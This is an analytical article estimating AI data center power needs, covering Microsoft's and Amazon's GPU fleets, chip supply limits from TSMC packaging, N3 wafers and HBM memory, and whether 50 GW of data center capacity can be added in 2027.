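Dividing 1.993 GW by 2.2 million GPUs gives 906 watts per GPU. That is too little for H100 servers, which need 1,275 watts per GPU before any switches or storage. Among common Nvidia data center GPUs, only the older A100 needs less than 906 watts at the server, at 813. If 1.993 GW were server power, about 80% of the fleet would have to be A100s, which contradicts Zitron's description of the fleet.

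The figure makes sense if it counts only the chips. An H100 has a TDP of 700 watts, a GB200 GPU 1,200 and a GB300 GPU 1,400. A fleet of 66% Hopper GPUs and 34% Blackwell GPUs, with the Blackwells split evenly between the GB200 and GB300, averages 906 watts per GPU. That mix fits the description of "predominantly" H100s and H200s with some Blackwells. With servers, networking and storage, the same fleet needs about 3.7 GW of IT power.

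The $50 billion fits this mix less well, because the fleet would have cost about $71 billion at Epoch AI's midpoint prices. Microsoft may get large discounts, or it may have fewer Blackwells than the estimate based on power. But even if every GPU were an H100, the fleet would need 3.2 GW of IT power. Zitron's 1.993 GW is therefore too low by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9.

Other sites also point to a higher figure per GPU. *Where Are All The Data Centers*, an earlier article in Zitron's newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, puts the first Colossus site at around 300 MW for about 200,000 H100s and H200s plus an unknown number of GB200s. That is up to 1,500 watts per GPU, and at 1,500 watts Microsoft's fleet would need 3.3 GW. Bergen (2025), in *Nscale Plans to Build Massive Texas AI Data Center for Microsoft*, reports that about 104,000 GB300s will share up to 240 MW at a Texas site the developer Nscale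 is building for Microsoft. That is up to 2,300 watts each.

Bloomberg's 2 GW seems to confirm Zitron's figure, but it conflicts with the chip count. Two gigawatts of IT power can run at most 1.4 million H100s, 800,000 fewer than the documents list. The two reports agree if Bloomberg's figure also covers only the chips, or if it leaves out some of the places where Microsoft's GPUs run. Accounts of its scope conflict. 李's *算力短缺倒逼AI基建扩张，微软拟将数据中心容量提高两倍至38GW*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, says the 12 GW covers owned and leased data centers but excludes computing rented from neoclouds such as CoreWeave. ServerNews' *Microsoft намерена получить 38 ГВт мощностей ЦОД к 2032 году* (2026) says it includes neoclouds.

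The correction closes most of the gap in gigawatts. Microsoft's announced additions come to about 5 GW, so if AI chips used only 2 GW, at least 3 GW would be unexplained. At a hyperscaler's PUE of 1.2, the corrected fleet needs 3.8 to 4.5 GW of facility power, which leaves 0.5 to 1.2 GW unexplained. The actual remainder is somewhat larger because some of the GPUs were running before those additions began. Ordinary servers could account for it. For example, a new Microsoft site near Atlanta is due to add about 300 MW this year, mainly for conventional processors.

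The number of chips is harder to explain. ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026) reports that Microsoft had planned to have 1.8 million accelerators by the end of 2024, and that experts had forecast about twice the 2.2 million shown in the documents. If Microsoft met its 2024 target, it added only 400,000 in the next year and a half, while its capex reached $145 billion in the latest fiscal year alone.

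If a third of that $145 billion went to Blackwell GPUs at $40,000 each, Microsoft would have bought 1.2 million of them, or 100,000 a month. The mix inferred from the power figure has about 750,000 Blackwells, so 450,000 would be missing, or four and a half months of purchases. That is within Epoch AI's range for a normal delay. But if Blackwells made up only 10% of the fleet, nearly a million would be missing, or about ten months of purchases. Blackwells that Microsoft bought before the fiscal year began would widen the gap in both cases.

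So the result depends on how many of the GPUs are Blackwells. Zitron says he calculated the power from the exact mix of GPUs in operation, and publishing that mix would narrow the range considerably. He also says he couldn't confirm whether the 2.2 million included every Microsoft GPU, since OpenAI might have a separate allocation.

eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026) reports that Microsoft rejected the Guardian's estimates as inaccurate and based on incorrect assumptions. However, Microsoft doesn't disclose how many GPUs it has. Sources also disagree about how much Microsoft has built. Zitron found that the vast majority of the Microsoft projects he could identify had barely started, but SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, which uses a building-by-building model, reports unprecedented growth in the capacity Microsoft built for itself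 in 2024 and 2025.

### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon provides the clearest evidence of chips without power. In October 2026 Business Insider reported on internal emails about Early Rack Receipt, a process in which Amazon takes ownership of finished Nvidia racks before a data center is ready for them. Amazon expected about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August and about $3 billion a month after that. According to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), some US sites lacked the power to switch the racks on, so Amazon kept them in intermediary warehouses. One team complained that it had no clear forecast for installing them.

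An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice". Amazon also denied that it lacked a workable plan for installing its racks overall, according to *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (SecurityDog, 2026), a German forum summary of the report.

The amounts are large in dollars but small next to Nvidia's sales. At $4 million per rack, $5 billion buys 1,250 racks, or 90,000 GPUs, which need about 200 MW of IT power. The $3 billion in each later month adds 54,000 GPUs and 120 MW. If Amazon had installed none of these racks by the end of October, it would have had $11 billion of them in storage. Their 198,000 GPUs would need 440 MW, about 4% of the IT power needed by the GPUs Nvidia sold from February to October.

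Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. That is about 185,000 a month, more than three times the number of GB300 GPUs expected under the new process. Many of them are probably Amazon's own Trainium chips, so the rate doesn't prove that the stored racks are being installed.

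Some of the backlog isn't new. Amazon used to pay for equipment only after installing it, so suppliers bore the cost of racks in transit, according to another Wallstreetcn article, 龙's *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*. Early Rack Receipt moves that cost to Amazon even if the racks wait no longer than before. But the article also describes real obstacles to installation, such as a shortage of plumbers and electricians in West Texas so severe that Amazon is paying for housing where construction workers can live for two or three years.

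### Rental prices and shortages

Rents for the GPUs already running are strong. We would expect them to be weak if buyers were storing GPUs because they had no use for them. The article on Amazon's racks cites an index of spot rents for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, at neoclouds and other smaller providers. The index stood at $6.01 an hour in October 2026, up 40% from its January low of $4.29 and close to its March record of $6.11. Rich Privorotsky, a Goldman Sachs trader, noted that even old A100s were still earning solid rents.

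At $6.01 an hour, a GPU rented all month earns about $4,400, or 8% of the per-GPU price of a GB300 rack. Hyperscalers charge different prices and have running costs, but owners lose a lot of money each month a rack sits in a warehouse.

High rents don't show how large the backlog is, though. If Zitron is right, running GPUs would also be scarce, because chips in storage can't be used. The rents are evidence against weak demand, but they are consistent with either a normal delay or a long one.

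Company statements have the same limitation. Microsoft said in July that demand for its cloud service, Azure, still exceeded capacity and that it quickly earned money from new capacity. It was also giving chips to its own Copilot assistant ahead of Azure customers, according to *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had limited new cloud subscriptions in some US and European regions. It also reported that Microsoft executives regretted pausing some data center projects in early 2025, when the chief financial officer at the time feared overbuilding. That pause would help explain why chips later arrived before the buildings were ready.

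Amazon's cloud division promised Jassy in 2023 that its capacity shortage would end by 2027, but it now expects demand to exceed capacity that year too. Executives have a reason to present delays as a sign of strong demand. Signed contracts are better evidence of demand, and 鲍 (2026) reports in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* that the division has a $578 billion order backlog, about three years of its current revenue.

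### Telling transit from a stockpile

The amount of new capacity that starts running each quarter can help distinguish chips in normal transit from a growing stockpile. If sales grow 2.5 times a year and the delay between sale and switch-on is half a quarter to two quarters, the capacity switched on in a quarter should be 63% to 89% of the capacity sold in it. Nvidia's customers have been buying GPUs that need nearly 4 GW of IT power a quarter, so they should be switching on about 2.5 to 3.6 GW a quarter. A lower figure for several quarters in a row would mean that the typical delay is longer than six months.

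Chips in transit should be no more than about two quarters old, so large numbers of GB200s still in warehouses at the end of 2026 would suggest a stockpile. For Amazon, two quarters of deliveries at $3 billion a month come to $18 billion, or about 0.7 GW, and a warehouse stock well above that would also suggest a stockpile.

Company accounts offer a partial check on whether chips are in use. Companies start depreciating a server when they put it into service, so if they are stockpiling chips, their equipment purchases should keep rising without a matching rise in depreciation two quarters later. Financing deals can obscure this pattern. For example, Amazon was seeking to sell about $8 billion of Blackwell chips to outside investors and lease them back, which could take the chips off its balance sheet.

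Direct measurements of power at each site would be better. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, a product for subscribers, compares the power needed for chip shipments with capacity at more than five thousand facilities and flags operators that don't have enough. But reports on individual sites can mislead. Zitron complains in his newsletter that journalists describe projects as "operational" when only some of the buildings are running. He makes this complaint about Microsoft's "Fairwater" sites, but eWeek reports that the first facility in Wisconsin became fully operational in June and that the one next to it is due in 2028.

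Cloud bills are another check, since customers mostly pay for chips they can use. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 as 1.64 million H100e based on its cloud spending and 1.74 million based on its disclosed power capacity, a gap ratio of 1.06. OpenAI's chips were therefore almost certainly running, but they made up only about an eighth of the computing capacity Nvidia had sold by then.

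## Can chip makers supply what the power forecasts assume?

Chip makers can probably supply the growth that US grid operators were forecasting in mid-2025. The most detailed published check found the opposite, but chip sales have since exceeded its estimate of world output. Steeper forecasts for 2027 are more doubtful, because advanced chip and memory factories are short of capacity.

The consultancy London Economics International tested utilities' load forecasts by working out how many chips the expected data centers would need. It wrote the report, *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group. Utilities plan power plants and gas pipelines around these forecasts, and other customers usually pay if the data centers never arrive.

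### From grid forecasts to chips

The consultancy added up data center forecasts from grid operators and utilities covering 77% of US generating capacity, using the low case wherever a forecaster gave a range. Forecast demand in those areas rises from just under 9 GW in 2024 to 65 GW in 2030, an increase of 57 GW, or 9.5 GW a year.

It converted gigawatts to chips using the TDP of the most efficient AI chip of 2023. It assumed that 59% of IT power goes to computing and the rest to storage and networking, and a PUE of 1.2. With the H100's 700 watts, that gives 700 ÷ 0.59 × 1.2 = 1,424 watts per chip. It then raised the figure by 3.04% a year because transistors are getting denser, to 1,512 watts in 2025 and 1,756 in 2030. At those rates, 57 GW takes 35 million chips, or 5.8 million a year.

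The consultancy started its estimate of world output from the 3.85 million data center GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped in 2023. It assumed growth of 19% in 2024, 11% in 2025, 10% a year through 2028 and 7.6% a year after that, an average of 10.7% a year. The table multiplies each year's output by that year's watts per chip.

| Year | World output | Facility power per chip | Power needed |
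|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5.1 million | 1,512 W | 7.7 GW |
| 2026 | 5.6 million | 1,558 W | 8.7 GW |
| 2027 | 6.2 million | 1,605 W | 9.9 GW |
| 2028 | 6.8 million | 1,654 W | 11.2 GW |
| 2029 | 7.3 million | 1,704 W | 12.4 GW |
| 2030 | 7.8 million | 1,756 W | 13.8 GW |
| Total | 38.7 million | | 63.6 GW |

The total matches the consultancy's 63 GW, and 57 GW is 90% of that. The United States has a little under half of the world's data center capacity, and other regions are expanding too, so the consultancy concluded that the forecasts were not credible.

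### Growth, watts and the starting count

The growth rates are the weakest input because they describe the whole semiconductor industry. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* estimates that generative AI chips will bring in about half of the industry's 2026 revenue from fewer than 20 million units. The industry sold 1.05 trillion chips in 2025, so 20 million is about 0.002% of the total. (Deloitte's figure of 0.2% is a hundred times too high.) Accelerator output can therefore multiply with little effect on the industry's total volume, especially if accelerators take wafers from other products.

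The required US share is very sensitive to the assumed growth in GPU supply. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a range of 30% to 100% for that growth. Growth of 30% a year after 2025, with everything else unchanged, raises world output over the six years to 108 GW and cuts the required US share from 90% to 53%. At about 32%, the share falls to half. Actual growth was much faster. Epoch AI estimates that 2.7 times as much computing capacity was installed in 2025 as in 2024. Sales measured in gigawatts grow more slowly, by a factor of about 1.8 a year.

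Whether the table's 1,558 watts per chip is right depends on what "chip" means. Nvidia sold about 5 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs from February to October 2026, and they need about 15 GW of facility power, or 3,000 watts each, nearly twice the table's figure. But each of those GPUs has two processor dies, so each die needs about 1,500 watts, which is close to the table's figure. The consultancy that made the table deliberately held the silicon area of a chip constant, because factories produce a fixed area of silicon rather than a fixed number of chips.

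The consultancy's figure for world chip output, 5.6 million for the full year, is too low whether a chip means a die or a package. Nvidia alone sold about 10 million dies in nine months. Counted as packages, its sales were 5 million, which nearly equals the world total before including any sales by Google, Amazon or AMD. Each package also draws twice the assumed power.

The starting count errs in the other direction. The 3.85 million chips counted for 2023 include 3.76 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's data center revenue for almost the same period was $47.5 billion, or at most $12,600 per GPU. H100s cost $27,000 to $35,000 at the time, so the count must include many cheaper, less powerful models. Epoch AI's sales table lists 1.3 million of Nvidia's main AI GPUs for that year, plus 1.0 million Google TPUs that the consultancy left out.

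Multiplying the TDP of the chips in Epoch's table by 2.5 gives 2.7 GW of facility power for 2023. The consultancy's inputs give 5.5 GW, about twice as much, so its series began too high and then grew far too slowly.

By 2025 the series in the table was too low. Based on the estimates in the earlier sections, chips sold in 2025 need about 10 GW of IT power, and those sold in 2026 about 18 GW. At 1.3 watts of facility power per watt of IT power, they need 13 GW and 23 GW in total, but the table has 7.7 GW for 2025 and 8.7 GW for 2026. The gap ratios, 1.7 and 2.7, both exceed the combined uncertainty in chip counts and overhead, which is about 1.6×.

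Quarterly data support the same conclusion. Voronoi's graphic *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million H100e, including 2.96 million from Nvidia and 976,000 from Google. At roughly 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt of IT power, those chips need about 4.9 GW of facility power, while the consultancy had allowed 7.7 GW for the whole year.

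### What is left of the argument

The claim that the United States would need 90% of the world's chips does not hold. Two years of chip sales already need 36 GW, more than half of the consultancy's six-year total. If sales stayed at their 2026 level of 23 GW a year through 2030, the total including 2025's 13 GW would be 128 GW, and the 57 GW for the United States would be 45% of it.

The conclusion holds under a stricter test. The 57 GW leaves out 23% of the country, and scaling it up to the whole country gives 74 GW. Utilities forecast the power that customers draw, which is less than the rated power of their equipment. If data centers draw 70% of their capacity, 74 GW of demand requires 106 GW of capacity. Half of world chip sales would cover that if sales in gigawatts grew by 28% a year after 2026, far below the recent rate.

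The consultancy was probably right that the forecasts were too high for 2025 alone. It calculated that they implied more than 6 million chips that year, or just over 9 GW. That is about 70% of the 13 GW that all chips sold worldwide in 2025 would need, and not all of those chips were running by the end of the year. Conventional servers would account for some of the 9 GW, but probably not enough to bring the US share down to half.

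London Economics International also treated the chip shortage as evidence that developers request more power than they plan to use. That inference no longer works, but the direct evidence of duplicate requests doesn't depend on chips. Filing the same project in several places costs developers little, and many of the requests behind utilities' forecasts come from customers who have not signed a contract. A utility that owns its power plants also has little reason to question these requests, since regulators let it earn a return on what it builds. After American Electric Power Ohio introduced a special tariff, its queue shrank by more than half.

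Some grid operators already forecast less new demand than data center developers plan. According to *AI for AI* (2026), Texas has about 100 GW of planned data center capacity, but the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, forecast in 2025 that data centers and cryptocurrency mining would add 33 GW by 2031. Even that increase equals 36% of ERCOT's record peak of 91 GW. A chip count can test only part of the forecast, because cryptocurrency miners don't use accelerators.

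A chip count also can't show which utility's forecast is wrong. Even if the world makes enough chips for 57 GW of new US demand, a particular state may get few of them. An error in a local forecast matters to customers because, as the consultancy points out, a data center lasts about 15 years and a gas plant 30 to 40. Customers could still be paying for a plant long after the data center that justified it has closed.

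### Extrapolating the growth in chips

In January 2025, Pilz, Mahmood and Heim took the opposite approach in *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, a report for the research institute RAND. They assumed that AI chip supply would keep growing exponentially and calculated how much power the chips would need. RAND's newsletter summary, *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), gives 10 GW of additional capacity in 2025 and totals of 68 GW in 2027 and 327 GW in 2030. For comparison, all the world's data centers had a capacity of 88 GW in 2022, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*.

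The starting point was somewhat low. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, cites the RAND work for a total of about 21 GW in 2025. Epoch AI estimates 30 GW for all the chips sold through that year, or 1.4 times as much. The difference is within the uncertainty of the chip counts, and part of it comes from chips that were sold but not yet running.

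Going from 21 to 68 GW in two years requires growth of 1.8 times a year, the same as the recent growth in gigawatts sold. On that path, the total for 2026 would be 38 GW. The chips sold by the end of 2026 need about 39 GW of IT power, or 51 GW of facility power, which is 1.3 times the extrapolated total.

Chip makers can supply the 68 GW that RAND forecasts for 2027, and the forecast is probably low. If 2027 sales matched the 23 GW of 2026, cumulative sales would reach 74 GW. With a delay of one quarter between sale and use, about 6 GW of that would not yet be in use at the end of the year, leaving 68 GW running. The forecast will therefore come true even if sales don't grow, provided that operators can find the power and buildings for the chips.

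The extrapolation succeeded because chip supply kept growing, which nobody could have confirmed in January 2025. The method doesn't account for chip factories, so it can't predict when growth will slow. Reaching 327 GW in 2030 would require growth of 1.7 times a year for another three years.

### How packaging forecasts have fared

Forecasts of TSMC's CoWoS packaging have been wrong in both directions, even though forecasts based on factory capacity look more solid than extrapolations. Bajarin (2026), in *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough*, reviews old forecasts from several analysts. One from August 2023 put industry capacity at about 15,000 wafers a month, rising to 20,000–25,000 in the second half of 2024 and 25,000–30,000 in 2025. According to that forecast, packaging was unlikely to remain a bottleneck after 2024.

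Epoch AI estimates from industry reports that actual capacity was 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. At the midpoints of these ranges, capacity was 1.7 times the forecast for 2024 and 2.5 times the forecast for 2025. Even average capacity over 2025, about 54,000 wafers a month, was twice the forecast. The forecast assumed growth of about 35% a year, but capacity grew by a factor of about 2.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025.

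A January 2025 forecast put TSMC's packaging capacity above 80,000 wafers a month by the fourth quarter of that year. Bajarin measures the 2023 miss against this number and gets a factor of 2.7 to 3.2. But the 2025 forecast was itself too high by at least 7%, or about 14% at Epoch's midpoint. Actual capacity is also uncertain because TSMC doesn't publish it.

Revenue forecasts missed by more. A June 2023 model put 2027 revenue from AI computing chips at $125 billion, and Nvidia's data center business alone took in 60% of that in a single quarter of 2026. Forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry over the same period were fairly accurate. A January 2024 model was 2.3% too high for 2024, and 2025 sales were 10.8% above its estimate. A forecaster could be nearly right about the industry and still badly wrong about accelerators, as London Economics International was.

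### Limits on supply in 2027 and 2028

The tightest limit on AI chip supply has moved from packaging to making the processor dies. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article, that AI chips will take just under 60% of the output of TSMC's N3 process in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC also uses N3, its 3-nanometer generation, to make phone and laptop processors.

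The 60% figure is much higher than Epoch AI's finding that the four largest accelerator designers used only about 12% of advanced logic wafers in 2025, mostly because the two differ in date and scope. Epoch's 12% is a share of the 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers in TSMC's 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer (N3) generations combined, so the designers used about 400,000. Most accelerators sold that year used the older generation. In 2026, Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use N3. TSMC was shipping N3 wafers at a rate of about 1.5 million a year in late 2025, and 60% of that is more than 900,000 wafers. The 60% also includes ordinary processors and networking chips for AI servers.

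Taking more wafers from phones would help only a little. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of 2026's smartphone wafers to AI, about 109,000, would make 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more Ironwood TPUs. The Rubin GPUs would need 2.5 GW of IT power, about a seventh of the 2026 total. By 2027 AI would already have most of the wafers that phone makers could give up. Even if AI then took all of N3, its share could rise only from 86% to 100%, a factor of 1.16.

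Further growth therefore depends on new factories. TSMC has to build more cleanroom space before it can install equipment, and in March 2026 Chiam and colleagues expected that the company would be unable to fully meet demand for two years. Accelerators can also move to N2, the next generation, and customers can turn to Samsung or Intel.

Their wafer figures also allow a rough estimate for 2027:

wafers for AI × accelerators per wafer × IT watts per accelerator = IT power

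If N3 output stayed at its late-2025 rate and 86% of it went to AI, AI chips would get 1.3 million wafers. The smartphone example implies 6.4 Rubin GPUs per wafer, so those wafers would yield 8.5 million GPUs, which would need about 30 GW of IT power. If the wafers went to Ironwood TPUs instead, the chips would need 20 to 34 GW, depending on what Google's published power figure covers. Each 10% increase in N3 output would add about 3 GW, and Blackwell GPUs made on the older process would add more.

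This figure is closer to an upper limit on sales than a forecast. The same calculation for 2026 gives 21 GW from N3 alone, although most of the accelerators Nvidia sold that year were Blackwells, which aren't made on N3. Wafers also take months to become finished accelerators, so customers will receive much of the late-2026 output in 2027.

The limits from packaging and memory for 2026 are in the same range:

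| Component | Supply | Accelerators it allows | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging, 2026 | 1.02 million wafers | 14.3 million GB300 GPUs | 32 GW |
| High-bandwidth memory, 2026 | 4.3 billion gigabytes | 15.0 million GB300 GPUs | 33 GW |
| N3 logic, 2027, at late-2025 output | 1.3 million wafers | 8.5 million Rubin GPUs | 30 GW |

The packaging row uses Epoch AI's capacity estimates for the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, at 14 packages per wafer. The memory row comes from Chiam and colleagues' estimate that a 25% cut in consumer device shipments would free 27.7 billion gigabits of memory, nearly 80% of the year's demand for HBM. The memory row uses 288 GB per GPU.

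The two 2026 limits agree to within 5%, though they come from different evidence. Both are well above the estimate of 18 GW sold in 2026, partly because some of the packaging and memory goes into chips that customers will receive in 2027, and some packages fail. The 18 GW estimate is also probably low, since Nvidia's GPUs alone accounted for 11 to 12 GW in nine months.

Memory may be the harder limit to raise. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and the ratio is approaching four with HBM4, which Rubin uses. Memory makers also have less reason than before to switch production to HBM, because shortages have pushed profit margins on ordinary memory close to or above those on HBM. Chiam and colleagues think accelerator makers will have to pay more to get extra supply in 2027. The IEA expects the HBM shortage to last through at least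 the end of 2027.

The number of gigawatts that a given amount of memory supports depends on the chip. A Rubin GPU has the same 288 GB of memory as a GB300 but needs 62% more IT power at full rack rating, so the memory in the table would support 54 GW of Rubin GPUs. Rubin Ultra, its planned successor, will carry about four times as much memory per GPU, which will probably reverse this gain in gigawatts per unit of memory.

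The packaging shortage has eased. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC is matching its packaging plans to the number of N3 wafers it can make. Customers can also use outside packaging companies such as Amkor, or Intel's competing process, which some TPUs and Trainium chips use. But Bajarin reports that in July 2026 TSMC still described packaging as tight enough to limit its customers' growth.

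London Economics International's method is more useful for testing steeper and more recent forecasts. Goldman Sachs analysts Wei, Struyven and Dart expect US data center capacity to more than double in two years, to about 95 GW at the end of 2027, which means adding at least 47 GW. Chips sold worldwide in 2026 need about 23 GW of facility power. If sales in gigawatts grow 1.8-fold again, the 2027 chips will need another 42 GW, which is about what the N3 estimate allows.

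The United States would then need more than 70% of two years' chip output if all the new capacity ran AI chips. That is about 1.5 times its usual share of roughly half, which is just within the 1.6× uncertainty in the chip counts, so the forecast is narrowly consistent with chip supply. It would be easier to meet if conventional servers filled part of the new capacity, or if the 95 GW included buildings that were not yet full.

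## Can 50 gigawatts be added in 2027?

Builders could plausibly finish 50 GW of data centers in 2027, but chip makers won't supply enough accelerators to fill them by the end of that year. Suppliers' plans imply that roughly 30 GW of new AI equipment will start running in 2027. The rest of the capacity would power ordinary servers or go unused until racks arrive.

SemiAnalysis published the 50 GW forecast in October in *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), as a reply to Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter. On the All-In Podcast, Gerstner had called SemiAnalysis's earlier forecast of 43 GW too aggressive. By SemiAnalysis's account, he had a "hunch" that only about 25 GW would get built.

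SemiAnalysis counts capacity in IT power and includes data centers of every kind. Its 50 GW figure is worldwide and equals 65 GW of facility power, at 1.3 watts of facility power per watt of IT power. Dylan Patel, the firm's founder, put the American share at about 35 GW, according to 李's *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, a Wallstreetcn report on an October panel.

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that at the end of 2026 the United States will have 56 GW, China over 24 GW and the rest of the world about 31 GW. Adding 50 GW in 2027 would increase that total of about 111 GW by 45%. Adding 35 GW of it in the United States would be 1.7 times the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis forecast for the country in 2026. The United States would then end 2027 with 91 GW, close to the 95 GW that Goldman Sachs expects.

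Gerstner's 25 GW is hard to defend as a world figure. If the United States kept its 70% share, it would add 17.5 GW, less than in 2026. If he meant the United States alone, his guess implies 19% growth, and his and SemiAnalysis's estimates differ by a factor of 1.4.

### Campuses and leases

The best evidence that the world will add more than 25 GW in 2027 comes from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who count more than 24 GW in advanced construction at 40 campuses, all due that year. Most of the campuses are more than halfway done and already have their exterior cooling and electrical equipment. If all 40 open on time, a world total of 25 GW would leave less than 1 GW for all other sites, yet SemiAnalysis tracks several hundred others at an advanced stage. It puts the total under construction at 60 GW and reports that American hyperscalers are starting more of their own construction than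 ever before.

The article's subtitle gives a total of $1.3 trillion for leases signed so far in 2026, while its text gives slightly under $1 trillion of "binding / non-cancellable" leases. The larger total most likely includes leases that tenants can still cancel, and perhaps options to extend. Only the binding total is good evidence that someone will pay for a building.

Company filings suggest that the binding total is plausible. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Moody's had counted $662 billion of hyperscaler leases that had not yet begun. By August a Reuters count had reached about $1 trillion, according to techpartner.news' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech*. If both counts cover the same companies, the total grew by about $340 billion in roughly half a year, net of any leases that began in the meantime. SemiAnalysis also counts leases signed by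 AI labs and neoclouds, and its total runs to October.

The $1 trillion in leases would pay for roughly 33 GW of IT power at most. Buildings and power equipment cost about $15.6 billion per gigawatt, based on Van Nieuwerburgh's figures. With Epoch AI's capital recovery factor of 0.13, that comes to $2 billion a year, or $30 billion over a 15-year lease. Landlords also have to cover upkeep and profit, so the leases would pay for less than 33 GW. Some of that capacity will open after 2027. Meta, for example, will start paying rent on its shared projects in Texas and Louisiana in 2028 and 2029. The leases alone therefore can't support 50 GW in 2027, and the hyperscalers' own construction would have to supply a large part.

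### Build times

The 60 GW under construction gives a simple test of speed. If builders start projects at a steady rate and each takes T months, they complete 12/T of the pipeline in a year:

completions in 2027 = 60 GW × 12 ÷ T

The article was published 14.4 months before the end of 2027. The formula applies when T is at least that long, because nothing started after publication would then open by the end of that year.

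| Average build time | Completions in 2027 |
|---|---|
| 14.4 months | 50 GW |
| 18 months | 40 GW |
| 24 months | 30 GW |
| 29 months | 25 GW |

Construction starts have been rising, so more of the pipeline is recent than the formula assumes, which makes its results for the longer build times a little high.

Epoch AI dates the start of a project from the first visible land clearing, using satellite images and permits. It dates first operation to 150 days after the roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. On that schedule, a building needs a complete roof by early August 2027 to operate that year. An average of 14.4 months from start to first operation would leave about nine and a half months from land clearing to roof, which is very fast for a large campus.

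Adding 50 GW in 2027 is easier if SemiAnalysis excludes sites where crews are still clearing land from its 60 GW, or counts a building as finished before the racks are installed. Smaller projects can also be built quickly. Everlyn and colleagues cite 100 MW in 12 months in China. The year in which capacity is counted depends on the definition used, since Epoch AI notes that some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when its computing clusters come online.

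Delays could still reduce the total substantially. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported in July that up to half of that year's planned capacity could be late. SemiAnalysis disputes such claims. Over six months, its forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centers that North American hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for colocation sites. A stable forecast is not necessarily accurate, however, and Microsoft cut its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late.

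Delays only postpone capacity, however. If half of 2027's 50 GW slipped into 2028, half of 2026's additions would presumably have slipped into 2027. Counting only the US part of what slipped from 2026, about 10 GW, the total for 2027 would be around 35 GW rather than 25.

### Chips to fill the space

Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, which is roughly calendar 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Its data center revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $393 billion if data centers keep their 93% share of revenue in the current quarter, which is forecast at $130 billion. Growth of 75% would raise that to about $690 billion in fiscal 2028.

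At this year's $18 billion of Nvidia revenue per gigawatt of facility power, $690 billion corresponds to 38 GW. But rack cost per kilowatt rises 27% from the GB200 to Rubin, and if Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt rises equally, the same money covers only 30 GW. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, so higher prices may well account for some of the revenue growth. Broadcom plans to ship about 10 GW of chips in 2027. Together the two companies would supply chips for 40 to 48 GW of facility power, or 31 to 37 GW of IT power. That is in line with the limit of about 30 GW set by TSMC's N3 output, which excludes chips made on older processes.

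Some of those chips will still be in transit at the end of 2027. With a one-quarter delay from sale to use and sales growing 1.8 times a year, about 31% of the year's sales would be waiting:

6 GW waiting at the start + 31 to 37 GW sold − 10 to 11 GW waiting at the end = 27 to 32 GW switched on

That leaves 18 to 23 GW of the 50 GW for everything else. Amazon currently installs one chip every 14 seconds, and even if all of them were Trainium2s, they would need about 2 GW a year. Conventional servers might take another 4 GW, if the 38 GW that McKinsey's figures imply for 2025 grows by 10% a year. Chips from AMD and Chinese companies would take more. At most 12 to 17 GW would then remain, as finished halls without running equipment.

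This much empty space is plausible because, at 50 GW a year, 12 to 17 GW is three to four months of completions, and operators need time to fit out a hall and connect its racks. Chips on their way to a building and buildings waiting for chips can both accumulate in the same installation queue. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that vacancy in the main US markets fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. That is consistent with so much empty space because vacancy measures space without a tenant, so a leased hall with no servers counts as occupied.

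If only 25 GW opened, 21 GW would be left for AI after subtracting 4 GW for conventional servers, and 16 to 22 GW of accelerators would be without power at the end of 2027. That corresponds to a delay of about two quarters, the top of Epoch AI's range for a normal delay. Gerstner's guess is therefore compatible with the chip forecasts only if installation slows considerably.

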